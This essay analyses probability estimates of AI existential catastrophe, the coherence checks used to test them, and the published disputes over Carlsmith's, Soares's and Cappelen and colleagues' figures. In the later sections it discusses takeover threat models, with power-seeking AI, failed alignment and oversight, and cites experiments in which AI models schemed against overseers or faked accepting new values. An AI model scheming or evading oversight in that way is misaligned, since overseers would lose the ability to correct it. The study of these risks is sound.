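In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts considered a person detained in an invented region. The person belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also learned twelve facts about the person, such as language and employment, and how common each was in every tribe. They estimated the probability that the person came from each tribe, then the probabilities that the person was friendly and hostile. Two tribes were friendly and two were hostile, so the four tribe estimates should sum to 100%, and so should the friendly and hostile estimates. Half of the analysts used a structured technique that intelligence agencies teach, which involves rating how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

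| Answers that should total 100% | Average total, no technique | Average total, with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and hostile | 98% | 95% |
| The four tribes | 154% | 177% |

On average, the probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to about 100%, but individual analysts were less consistent. The published statistics imply that the totals had a standard deviation of 18 to 20 percentage points, so a total of 80% or 115% was not unusual.

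The same people gave the four tribes probabilities that summed to far more than 100%, partly because splitting a possibility into parts tends to raise its total judged probability. Passing the first test is therefore weak evidence of how someone handles a longer list. A forecaster whose estimates for catastrophe and survival sum to 100% may still overestimate the probability of each way AI could cause a catastrophe.

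In some other experiments on pairs of opposites, the totals came to about 100%, and in the rest they fell short. In an earlier study, intelligence analysts working through a series of two-way classification problems gave totals well below 100%, and training in how to update probabilities on evidence brought the totals closer to 100%. The analysts in the tribe puzzle also had an easy test, because they answered the two questions one after the other and could subtract the first answer from 100% to get the second.

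### Correcting answers that conflict

The usual way to correct incoherent answers is to replace them with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. If someone gives four exclusive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the correction is to take five points off each. For an event and its opposite, the method splits the gap between their total and 100% equally. Someone who gives catastrophe 5% and survival 80% would move to 12.5% and 87.5%.

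This correction always improves the two answers taken together, if the measure of error is the squared distance from what happens.

| What happens | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.0425 | 0.0313 |
| Catastrophe | 1.5425 | 1.5313 |

The total error falls by 0.0113 in both cases, which is half the square of the 15-point gap. But this improvement is guaranteed only for the pair of answers, not for each one. If humanity survives, 12.5% was a worse forecast of catastrophe than 5%, and the total improves only because 87.5% was a better forecast of survival than 80%. The same rule turns Carlsmith's 5.1% and the illustrative 22.5% from the survival chain into a 41.3% risk, but the guarantee is no reason to think that 41.3% is a better estimate than 5.1%.

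The guarantee also doesn't cover every check. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) states it for rules that only add and subtract probabilities. These include the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100%, but not the chain rule, which multiplies probabilities. A forecaster who adjusts the steps of a chain to match a direct estimate therefore has no guarantee that the new numbers are better.

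In the tribe puzzle, the correction cut the analysts' average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. The right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the twelve facts are independent within each tribe. The researchers also applied the correction to randomly generated probabilities, and it cut the error by 36%, from 33 points to 21. The analysts were more accurate than chance, but the correction helped them no more, proportionally, than it helped random numbers. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the analysts' average after correction.

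Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, which is better than answering 25% for every tribe, so the group as a whole knew something. But most of the reduction would have happened even with random answers, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe. That alone would cut their error from 33 points to 13.5.

### Giving coherent people more weight

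Coherence might also help identify the people who know most. Early studies found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small to detect one, and point to later work in which superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked 58 psychology students to give probabilities for four statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The researchers then averaged the students' answers, giving more weight to students whose probabilities were more consistent with one another. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average.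 Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different measure of error and found an improvement of up to 21.4%, which was the best result across three weighting formulas, three strengths of weighting and group sizes of up to 100.

The weighting worked better when related questions were far apart. One group of students saw the four statements about a topic together, while the other answered one statement on every topic before returning to the first. Staying coherent is harder in the second arrangement because few people remember the probability they gave 60 questions earlier. Collins and colleagues suggest that this difficulty makes the arrangement more informative. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers without trying, while someone who is guessing will probably contradict themselves. When the questions are together, anyone who understands the rule can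 make the answers agree.

Carlsmith's published versions resemble answers to questions asked together, because he adjusted them to agree, so their coherence is little evidence of how much he knows about AI.

A student's coherence on 59 topics poorly predicted their accuracy on the remaining one. Weighting forecasts by this coherence improved accuracy only slightly when the questions were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find trustworthy forecasters of AI catastrophe by testing their coherence on other subjects.

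The largest reported gain, 38%, came from Collins and colleagues' reanalysis of four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated how common certain genes were in two species of turtle. The participants received enough statistics to calculate the right answers, so the calculation that made their answers coherent also made them correct. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such data, so two of them could calculate perfectly from different guesses and reach different answers.

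Even in the turtle task, four participants satisfied the coherence rules only because they answered 50% to every question. Their answers were off by about 25 percentage points, but the strongest weighting treated these participants as experts. As a result, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of them.

The same habit weakened the check on opposites in the moon-landing questions, because a student who has no idea whether a statement is true can pass by giving both it and its negation 50%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored this check and used only the requirement that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin sum to the probability for either. A student who answers 50% to all three fails this test, because the first two answers sum to 100%.

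The method has also worked on real forecasts at a much larger scale. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to the more credible judges made the corrected forecasts significantly more accurate. But in the tribe puzzle, weighting did slightly worse than a simple average. Coherence is sometimes a useful sign of knowledge, depending on the questions and how researchers ask them.

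### Estimating by steps

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, to estimate quantities listed in almanacs. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate the quantity directly or to estimate several components, which were then multiplied together. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means too high or too low by a factor of ten.

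| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
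| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Estimating in steps reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about four times. For the small quantities, they report that steps increased the error by 458%, but division gives a median error about one and a half times as large.

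Breaking an estimate into steps helped most when direct guesses were far off. Three-quarters of the people who directly guessed the number of car accidents said about 1.5 million or less, when the answer was 24.1 million. People have little sense of numbers that size, and steps let them work with smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments. Using steps improved the estimates for all nine quantities that were both large and uncertain, and had little overall effect on the other six.

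The researchers thought that breaking a question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors in the parts do not all go the same way. The question about immigrants from Argentina failed the first condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer. One part was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two. The second condition matters because errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

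Chains of probabilities are especially prone to that second problem. When people multiply estimated quantities, they may guess too high on one and too low on another, so the errors partly cancel. But a forecaster who avoids probabilities near 100% guesses too low on every likely step.

It is also hard to say which group of questions AI catastrophe resembles. MacGregor and Armstrong chose their test cases by size, and suggested that very small probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism next year, might also count as extreme, but they did not test any. Breaking the estimate into steps may help if the true risk is one in a thousand, because direct guesses may well be too high, but it may do harm if the risk is 50%, which is an ordinary number. A forecaster would therefore have to know roughly how large the risk is before knowing which method to trust.

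They recommended checking whether people disagree less about the parts than about the whole, and using steps only where they do. Carlsmith's last step would have done poorly on this check, because it split the superforecasters who answered his questions into two camps.

Working through steps also made people less confident, but only slightly better at judging their own accuracy. People who estimated directly gave, on average, a 39% chance that their answer was within 10% of the truth, and 11% of their answers were. People who used steps gave a 33% chance on average, and 9% of their answers were that close. So feeling less confident after multiplying is not necessarily a reason to distrust the product.

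MacGregor and Armstrong also describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated the same quantity in two ways and, when the estimates disagreed, mostly settled on a figure in between. This is sensible if both estimates are about equally good, but if one is biased, the compromise keeps part of the bias.

### Language models as forecasters

AI language models are convenient to test because researchers can ask them thousands of questions, each in a fresh session with no memory of the last. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took questions from forecasting websites and wrote others from news articles. All the questions had known answers by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency. They measured accuracy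 with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with poor accuracy across the forecasters, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It also shows how often o1-mini's answers were more inconsistent than giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

| Check | Link with inaccuracy, website questions | Link with inaccuracy, news questions | o1-mini's failures, website | o1-mini's failures, news |
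|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Chain of two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Chain of three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the check. Consistency on the two chain checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. On the news questions, however, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about opposite outcomes were somewhat more accurate.

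A likely reason is the one that weakened the check on opposites for the psychology students. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes that check. The same forecaster fails the chain checks, because 50% times 50% is 25%, and they would still give 50% for both steps together. Passing a chain check takes much more understanding of how the events relate than passing the check on opposites. For forecasts of AI catastrophe, this favours comparing the product of the step probabilities with a separate direct estimate over checking that the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%.

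Some of the link comes from general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasting accuracy with scores on a general-knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These were weaker than the correlations for the chain checks, which thus seem to measure something the exam does not. But the study tested few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later models. The models tested date from 2024, so o1-mini's failure rates in particular are weak evidence about current systems.

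They also tried to make a model more accurate by enforcing consistency. They had GPT-4o mini answer a question together with related ones, such as its opposite or a paraphrase, and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. In some versions they repeated the process up to four times. The model became more consistent on the rules they enforced, but they saw no reliable improvement in its accuracy or in its consistency on other rules.

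This fits the arithmetic of correcting people's answers. When the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 110%, subtracting 5 points from each reduces the average squared error by only 0.0025 per answer, while always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. The analysts gained so much from correction because their answers for the four tribes added up to well over 150%. When answers already add up to nearly 100%, there is little to correct, and most of the error comes from not knowing the answer.

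### From short questions to a long-range outcome

Coherent answers can still be wrong. A student who is certain that Aldrin was the first man on the moon will give Armstrong 0%, Aldrin 100% and "one of the two" 100%. These answers pass every check, so a system that weights people by coherence will treat the student as an expert. Collins and colleagues found that the strongest weighting improved accuracy on average but backfired slightly more often, because it sometimes let someone who was coherent, certain and mistaken dominate the combined answer. Carlsmith's 5.1% and Soares's 77% can each belong to a coherent set of beliefs, so coherence alone is not enough to choose between them.

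The experiments also cover a narrow range of questions. Participants estimated facts in almanacs, solved puzzles with calculable answers, or forecast events a few months away. Researchers could average over many questions to see which method did better. Carlsmith estimated the probability of a single event that may take decades to resolve, and the conditions that make the checks work may not hold for it. For example, spacing out the moon-landing questions was informative because some students knew the answer, which kept their responses consistent, but nobody has comparable knowledge of whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070.

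Paleka and colleagues suggest that the link between consistency and accuracy may extend to longer periods, and they have built a test that could provide some evidence. It contains 3,000 consistency checks on 900 invented questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can measure a model's consistency now, but they can't tell whether the more consistent models were also more accurate until the questions resolve.

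## Whether the checks have changed published AI risk estimates

Kokotajlo's published estimate comes closest to having been changed by one of these checks. In his review of Carlsmith's report, the probabilities he gave the steps multiplied to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. Other forecasters who faced the same criticism have mostly kept their estimates or changed them without publishing a reason.

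### Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10%

Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021 with an estimate of about 5%. Soares then argued that this was far too low, and in May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. The note is one sentence long and doesn't explain the change. Soares may have persuaded him, but he may also have been influenced by the much higher figures from Lifland and Kokotajlo, or by improvements in AI systems during those thirteen months. Carlsmith had warned that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so a rise to just above 10% needs less explanation than it would if his view had been settled.

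The note gives no new answers for the six steps, and several sets of answers would produce the new total. Raising both of his 40% answers to 56% gives 10.1%, and raising only the fifth step from 40% to 78% gives 10.0%. The first change would mean that he had become more worried about how hard it is to build safe systems, while the second would mean that he had come to agree with Soares that a trillion-dollar AI disaster leaves little room for recovery. Carlsmith had told Soares that he was thinking about revising the fifth step, but he may instead have raised the overall figure without changing the steps. In that case, multiplying his published answers gives 5.1%, about half of his actual estimate.

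A doubling does not show that the first estimate was careless. A coherent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 5% can therefore expect up to a 50% chance of later being at 10% or more, but any higher chance would bring the average above 5%. Someone at 5% who is sure they will become more worried should already be above 5%.

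### His response to the superforecasters

The survey of superforecasters gave Carlsmith many independent answers to his own questions. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared the superforecasters' 1% estimate with the 5% in his original report. His own estimate had by then been above 10% for about a year, so they actually disagreed by more than a factor of ten. He wrote that he had updated towards them somewhat, but not heavily, and he gave no new number.

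He had three reasons for moving so little. The forecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less about AI than he does. But he noticed a weakness in the first reason. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about in writing and may be where good forecasters have their advantage. If so, their numbers could be good even though their written arguments did not persuade him.

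The part of him that did move was following a rule of probability. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, then lower numbers have to reduce it. Carlsmith added that the size of the reduction depends on how far he had expected the result. Suppose a forecaster at 12% had given a 75% chance to the superforecasters coming in lower. If that outcome takes the forecaster down one point to 11%, the unexpected outcome would have had to take them up three points to 15%, since

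0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 15% = 12%

Carlsmith thought he would have viewed the lower result as more likely beforehand, which makes a small reduction reasonable.

The survey asked every forecaster whether multiplying had distorted their answer, but Carlsmith treated the gap as a disagreement between people, not as an effect of multiplying. He grouped it with other outside evidence, such as markets and academic economists not seeming to expect explosive growth from AI. He therefore changed his estimate a little in response to the survey, but not because it had shown him an inconsistency in that estimate.

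### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog published his five steps in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everyone. He anticipated the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy, writing, as Harms quotes him, that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He also distinguished his case from Silver's forecast about Trump. He argued that a candidate who has passed the first three stages will very probably pass the rest, whereas it is not nearly certain that everyone dies even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody gets a warning.

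The distinction is sound, because the fallacy distorts an estimate most when one common cause drives all the steps. It is unclear whether his own chain has such a cause. His third step is that better alignment methods fail (30%), and his fourth is that no near miss leads humanity to shut the systems down (40%). Both assume that ordinary training has already failed to make the systems safe. If it failed because companies were in a hurry, the same hurry would make the next two failures more likely. Replacing his answers with 60% and 70% raises the product from 2.6% to 9.1%. But training might also fail so visibly that it frightens people into acting, and with 20% and 30% the product falls to 1.3%. A forecaster who says only that he conditioned on the earlier steps has not told readers which of these cases he imagined.

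Harms argues that the blogger had not conditioned properly, citing his remark in the review about taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging it by how similar claims usually turn out and ignoring its details. Harms objects that a list of steps already describes in detail how events unfold, so general rules of thumb no longer fit the later steps. The blogger also applied the outside view selectively. He acknowledged being more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and much more confident than people he respects, including Lifland. Deferring to others on every step lowered the product of his probabilities, but deferring to them on the conclusion would have raised his estimate. For example, someone who gave three-quarters weight to their own estimate of 2.6% and one-quarter to another person's 30% would report 9.5%.

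Harms talked to the blogger while writing the rebuttal, and they agreed on a clearer wording of the five steps. The blogger explained that his 10% chance of never building dangerous systems covers the very distant future and includes the possibility of a global ban. His estimate is therefore more optimistic than it looks beside Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070. If he accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of such systems by that date, the same chain of steps would give 1.9%.

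The blogger had supported his 70% chance that ordinary training is enough by pointing out that existing AI models are friendly. After Harms named several that had behaved badly, the blogger also conceded that the models had mostly lacked the ability to act independently, which is different from being nice. Harms, in turn, had read the review as relying on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. After another reader suggested that the blogger meant current alignment methods in general, Harms added a note that much of his section on the subject might fail.

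Harms credits the blogger with updating on some issues, but he gives no new total for any of these concessions, and the figure he argues against is 2.6%. The blogger told his readers that the odds of AI killing everyone or taking control of the world from humanity were one in fifty. Adding his separate 8% for deliberate misuse brings the total to about one in ten, if the two risks do not overlap.

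### Estimates that start from survival

Cappelen and colleagues began from the other end and asked how humanity might survive. They think that stories about AI destroying humanity strike people as speculative, and that asking for a survival story makes optimists defend speculations of their own. They name four "layers" of safety. Science may prove too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If such systems do arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Any one layer is enough, so catastrophe needs all four to fail:

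P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | everything else has failed)

This estimate multiplies the probabilities of the failures that lead to catastrophe, whereas Soares proposed multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Thinking about survival may change which considerations come to mind, but the format still tends to produce a low risk estimate when people give middling probabilities.

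Cappelen and colleagues calculated the result for several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a layer works if the earlier layers have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
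| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the result. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe 6,561 as the ratio between the two chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34%. It is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. They also miscalculate the lower end of the risk for a pessimist who gives every layer between 5% and 25%. They put the risk between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

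They do not adopt any one column as their own estimate, but they argue that the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI arrives in at least 20% of futures, and keeping the risk to 5% or less requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. The conclusion depends heavily on the 80% figure. If the plateaus' chance is 50%, the required chance of success rises to 90%. If it is 90%, the requirement falls to 50%, and if it is 95%, the risk is at most 5% even if alignment and oversight are certain to fail.

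They argue for limiting optimism partly because they consider a period of a few thousand years, and a ban or oversight would have to last that long. In their view, small risks accumulate when many AI systems operate in many places over such a period, even if safety methods usually keep ahead of danger. A risk of 0.01% a year adds up to 26% over 3,000 years, but a risk of 0.001% a year adds up to only 3%, and nobody can tell these two annual risks apart by intuition.

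### What the commentaries changed

Commentaries on the paper appeared in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*, with a reply dated December 2025. Some of the critics' objections would raise the estimate and others would lower it.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the method gives answers that are too high because humanity might survive in ways not on the list. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a form of oversight. Dung replies that broadening a definition to include a scenario helps only if the forecaster considered that scenario when choosing the number. He likewise rejects a catch-all layer called "other survival stories", because nobody can estimate the probability of a set of scenarios without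 some idea of what it contains.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in principle that their figures are upper bounds, and were happy to add worlds with many AI systems as a fifth story. They doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. If you have listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for some other reason. But people know the usual reasons for missing a party from watching many friends miss them, and nobody has watched a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

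They did not recalculate anything, although the concession weakens their main claim, because an upper bound cannot establish that the risk is at least 5%. If unlisted stories have a 20% chance of saving humanity once the four layers have failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 5%, and a larger chance lowers it further. In their other example, with the 80% limit on the plateaus, any chance that an unlisted story saves humanity brings the minimum below 5%.

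Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, raised a problem that works the other way. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which somebody deliberately causes a sudden catastrophe, from risks that build up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military and leaves them fragile. Her model for the second kind is financial crises, in which banks ran down their cash reserves for years without much trouble until a shock came that they could not absorb. If AI risk builds up like this, a technical plateau does not make humanity safe, because existing AI may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

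Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that in such a world the technical plateau had never happened, since AI turned out to be powerful enough to cause extinction over a long period. This keeps the formula valid by defining each layer as sufficient for survival. But forecasters must then estimate the probability that AI progress stalls at a level that is harmless for thousands of years, which is lower than the probability that it stalls at all. Suppose the moderate optimist's estimates ignored whether each success would last, and one success in ten doesn't. The risk is then 15.6% instead of 6.25%. Because a layer may not hold and survival stories may be missing, the product is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the risk.

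### Links between the layers

Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to each layer are independent of the challenges to the others. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a separate commentary, starts with the moderate optimist's four answers of 50% and argues that oversight depends on the layers before it. The best way to control powerful AI will probably involve other AI, which works only if somebody has managed to align it. Suppose half of the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods. Once alignment has failed they are useless, so oversight has a 25% chance and the risk becomes

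0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is a 50% increase over 6.25%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research, and assumes that each kind contributes equally. After the ban and alignment have failed, only one of the three remains, so the chance of oversight drops to 16.7% and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The formula already uses the chance that oversight works given that everything else has failed, so this is not a fault in the model. A forecaster who thought about that chance and answered 50% has nothing to correct. Grossi has shown how someone could answer 50% out of ignorance and be wrong, given what they know about how the layers fit together. That is the first error on Yudkowsky's list, applied here to survival stories. The result of Grossi's remedy also depends on how many kinds of oversight he names. Two kinds give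 25%, three give 16.7%, and ten, with one surviving, would give 5%. Splitting a chance equally among categories is as arbitrary as giving 50% to every step, and Grossi acknowledges that the principle behind it is controversial.

His point about failed attempts is harder to account for. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to try to ban advanced AI, funding for research dries up, and somebody builds a powerful system anyway. Safety researchers are then further behind than if nobody had tried a ban. The formula allows for the ban failing, but it does not distinguish a failed ban from no attempt at all, and oversight has a different chance of working in each case. A careful forecaster can average over both cases, but only after noticing that there are two, which no check on the arithmetic would reveal.

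### Disputes about the inputs

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, kept the formula but disputed the reasons for doubting one layer, alignment. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with human ones and will seek power as a means to almost any goal. Svarc answered that countries also have conflicting goals, and conflict alone does not destroy them. An agent can also want some power without wanting as much as possible. To undermine the alignment story, he argued, they would need to show that for a wide range of goals an AI's best plan is to seek power even if doing so destroys humanity. He also thought some of their evidence was poor, because they cited a list of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, and half its examples predate the training method they were criticising.

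Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never called successful alignment extremely unlikely. They said their considerations needed to lower its probability by only a few percentage points, and they cited newer experiments in which AI models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have accepted new values. A few points make little difference to the result. If the moderate optimist lowers the probability of alignment from 50% to 45%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 6.9%. If Svarc's arguments justified raising it to the strong optimist's 90%, the risk would fall to 1.25%. Svarc's arguments could therefore change the estimate substantially, but neither side said how much the exchange had changed its own probabilities.

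In a fourth commentary, on the chance of a ban, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over rapid automation could provide the political shock that leads to one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne knew of no good example of such unrest bringing a permanent ban on automating a field, and doubted that protest in one country would restrain the others. Nobody revised an estimate in this exchange either.

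### Putting the two bounds together

Dung also proposed his own check. If someone's arguments for catastrophe give a lower bound on its probability that is higher than the upper bound from their survival stories, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Dung calls this an independent test but gives no numbers for it.

The 1.1-percentage-point gap between Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% is not meaningful, because the 6.25% comes from an imaginary person who answers 50% to every question, and the two figures cover different periods and outcomes. Soares's 77% does conflict with the 6.25%, but this shows only that Soares is not a moderate optimist. The test can find a fault only when one person supplies both sets of answers about the same event. Even then, if survival stories do not reliably give an upper bound, as Vredenburgh objects, a conflict might come from a layer that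 fails to hold.

Other critics have regrouped the outcomes without estimating their probabilities. One set of public notes on Carlsmith's report points out that the future could still go badly if a step in his argument is false. For instance, alignment might be fairly easy, but the companies that pay for it could lose out to careless competitors, or someone could use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship. In Carlsmith's restated argument, 31.2 percentage points of survival come from futures in which safe systems are not much harder to build. If a tenth of those futures end badly anyway, the total risk from AI rises by 3.1 points to 8.3%, although the added risk may not be from the kind of catastrophe he was estimating. The notes recommend a tree in which success and disaster both have several requirements, but give no probabilities for it.

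Lifland's proposal to ask about reaching a lasting safe state has had a similar result. In a forum discussion he joined, a commenter suggested taking hopeful scenarios one at a time, asking whether each would be secure, and, if not, listing the remaining obstacles. The commenter thought the list might convince people that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely, and gave a personal estimate of 80%. The commenter assigned no probabilities to the obstacles, so there is nothing to multiply, and readers can't tell whether the 80% came from the list or was only illustrated by it. Another participant objected that most of the obstacles depend on the same few questions, such as how fast AI improves.

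### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. The cases above strongly support their view. Thoughtful people have published multi-step estimates of 2.6%, 5.1% and 77%, and the one prominent forecaster who doubled his figure did not explain why.

Grossi goes further, arguing that neither a particular number nor a range is defensible for the catch-all layer, and probably not for the catastrophe either. He accepts that the layer is the best-known way to represent survival stories nobody has thought of. But if it has a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 3.1%, and if it turns out to contain four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk is 0.39%. Inventors have often misjudged their own technology, which gives his argument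 some support. For example, Bell Laboratories at first turned down a patent application for the laser because nobody there could see a use for it in telephones.

But his own calculation still gives a range, because the catch-all can only reduce the chance that every survival story fails. Anyone who accepts the four answers of 50% must therefore put the risk between zero and 6.25%. The survival stories cannot supply the lower bound, which Dung would get from arguments for catastrophe. The catch-all does not invalidate those arguments, since Carlsmith's six steps together guarantee the outcome however many unknown stories exist. But unknown stories can make the individual estimates wrong. A survival story that Carlsmith never imagined might be a reason to lower his 40% for the fifth step, and nothing in the list would show this.

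Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the estimates match reality. Passing the checks would not settle that, but failing them would support the complaint. A minister who learns that a forecaster's survival stories and catastrophe steps give contradictory probabilities has good reason to ignore both.

Carlsmith's answer to this kind of scepticism does not depend on the checks either. He sympathised with people who distrust any forecast decades ahead, but thought it possible to do better than "brute agnosticism". He also said that people who try to influence the future are betting on what it will be like, whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that declines to regulate AI because the probabilities are unreliable has still acted as if the risk were tolerable. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but it is not a reason to trust 5% over 0.5%. Carlsmith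 said that he cared more about setting out the argument so that others could dispute it than about any specific number.

For some decisions, the exact estimate matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Bentham's Bulldog calls a 2.6% risk, his own estimate, insane and wants far more done to prevent catastrophe. Harms, who is much more pessimistic, agrees that the situation is dire. Their main policy disagreement is whether to stop building more powerful systems until better methods exist.

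Even agreement on a probability may not settle what a government should do. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If a regulator's limit is a 1% chance of disaster, and each of 1,000 decisions to deploy a new AI system adds 0.01%, no single decision comes near the limit, but together they carry a risk of 9.5%. The principle does not determine whether to judge the decisions one at a time or together. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a sophisticated regulator would consider that each deployment makes the next one harder to refuse, and that the accumulated risk must at some point cross any limit, though they conceded that it might be hard to tell when.

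The total also leaves out what a policy-maker most needs to know. The alignment fan in the table gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a risk of 21.6%. Somebody who gave them 40%, 50%, 20% and 10% would reach the same total. The first person should want money for research on alignment and oversight, and the second should probably want a treaty. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the useful quantity for choosing a strategy may be the probability of catastrophe if humanity adopts that strategy. A forecaster would then estimate the chain once for each policy and compare the results. An error that distorts both estimates in the same proportion cancels in their ratio, so such comparisons could avoid some of the unreliability that makes the totals hard to use. The error would not cancel if the policy changed how the steps depend on each other, as Grossi thinks a failed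 ban would.
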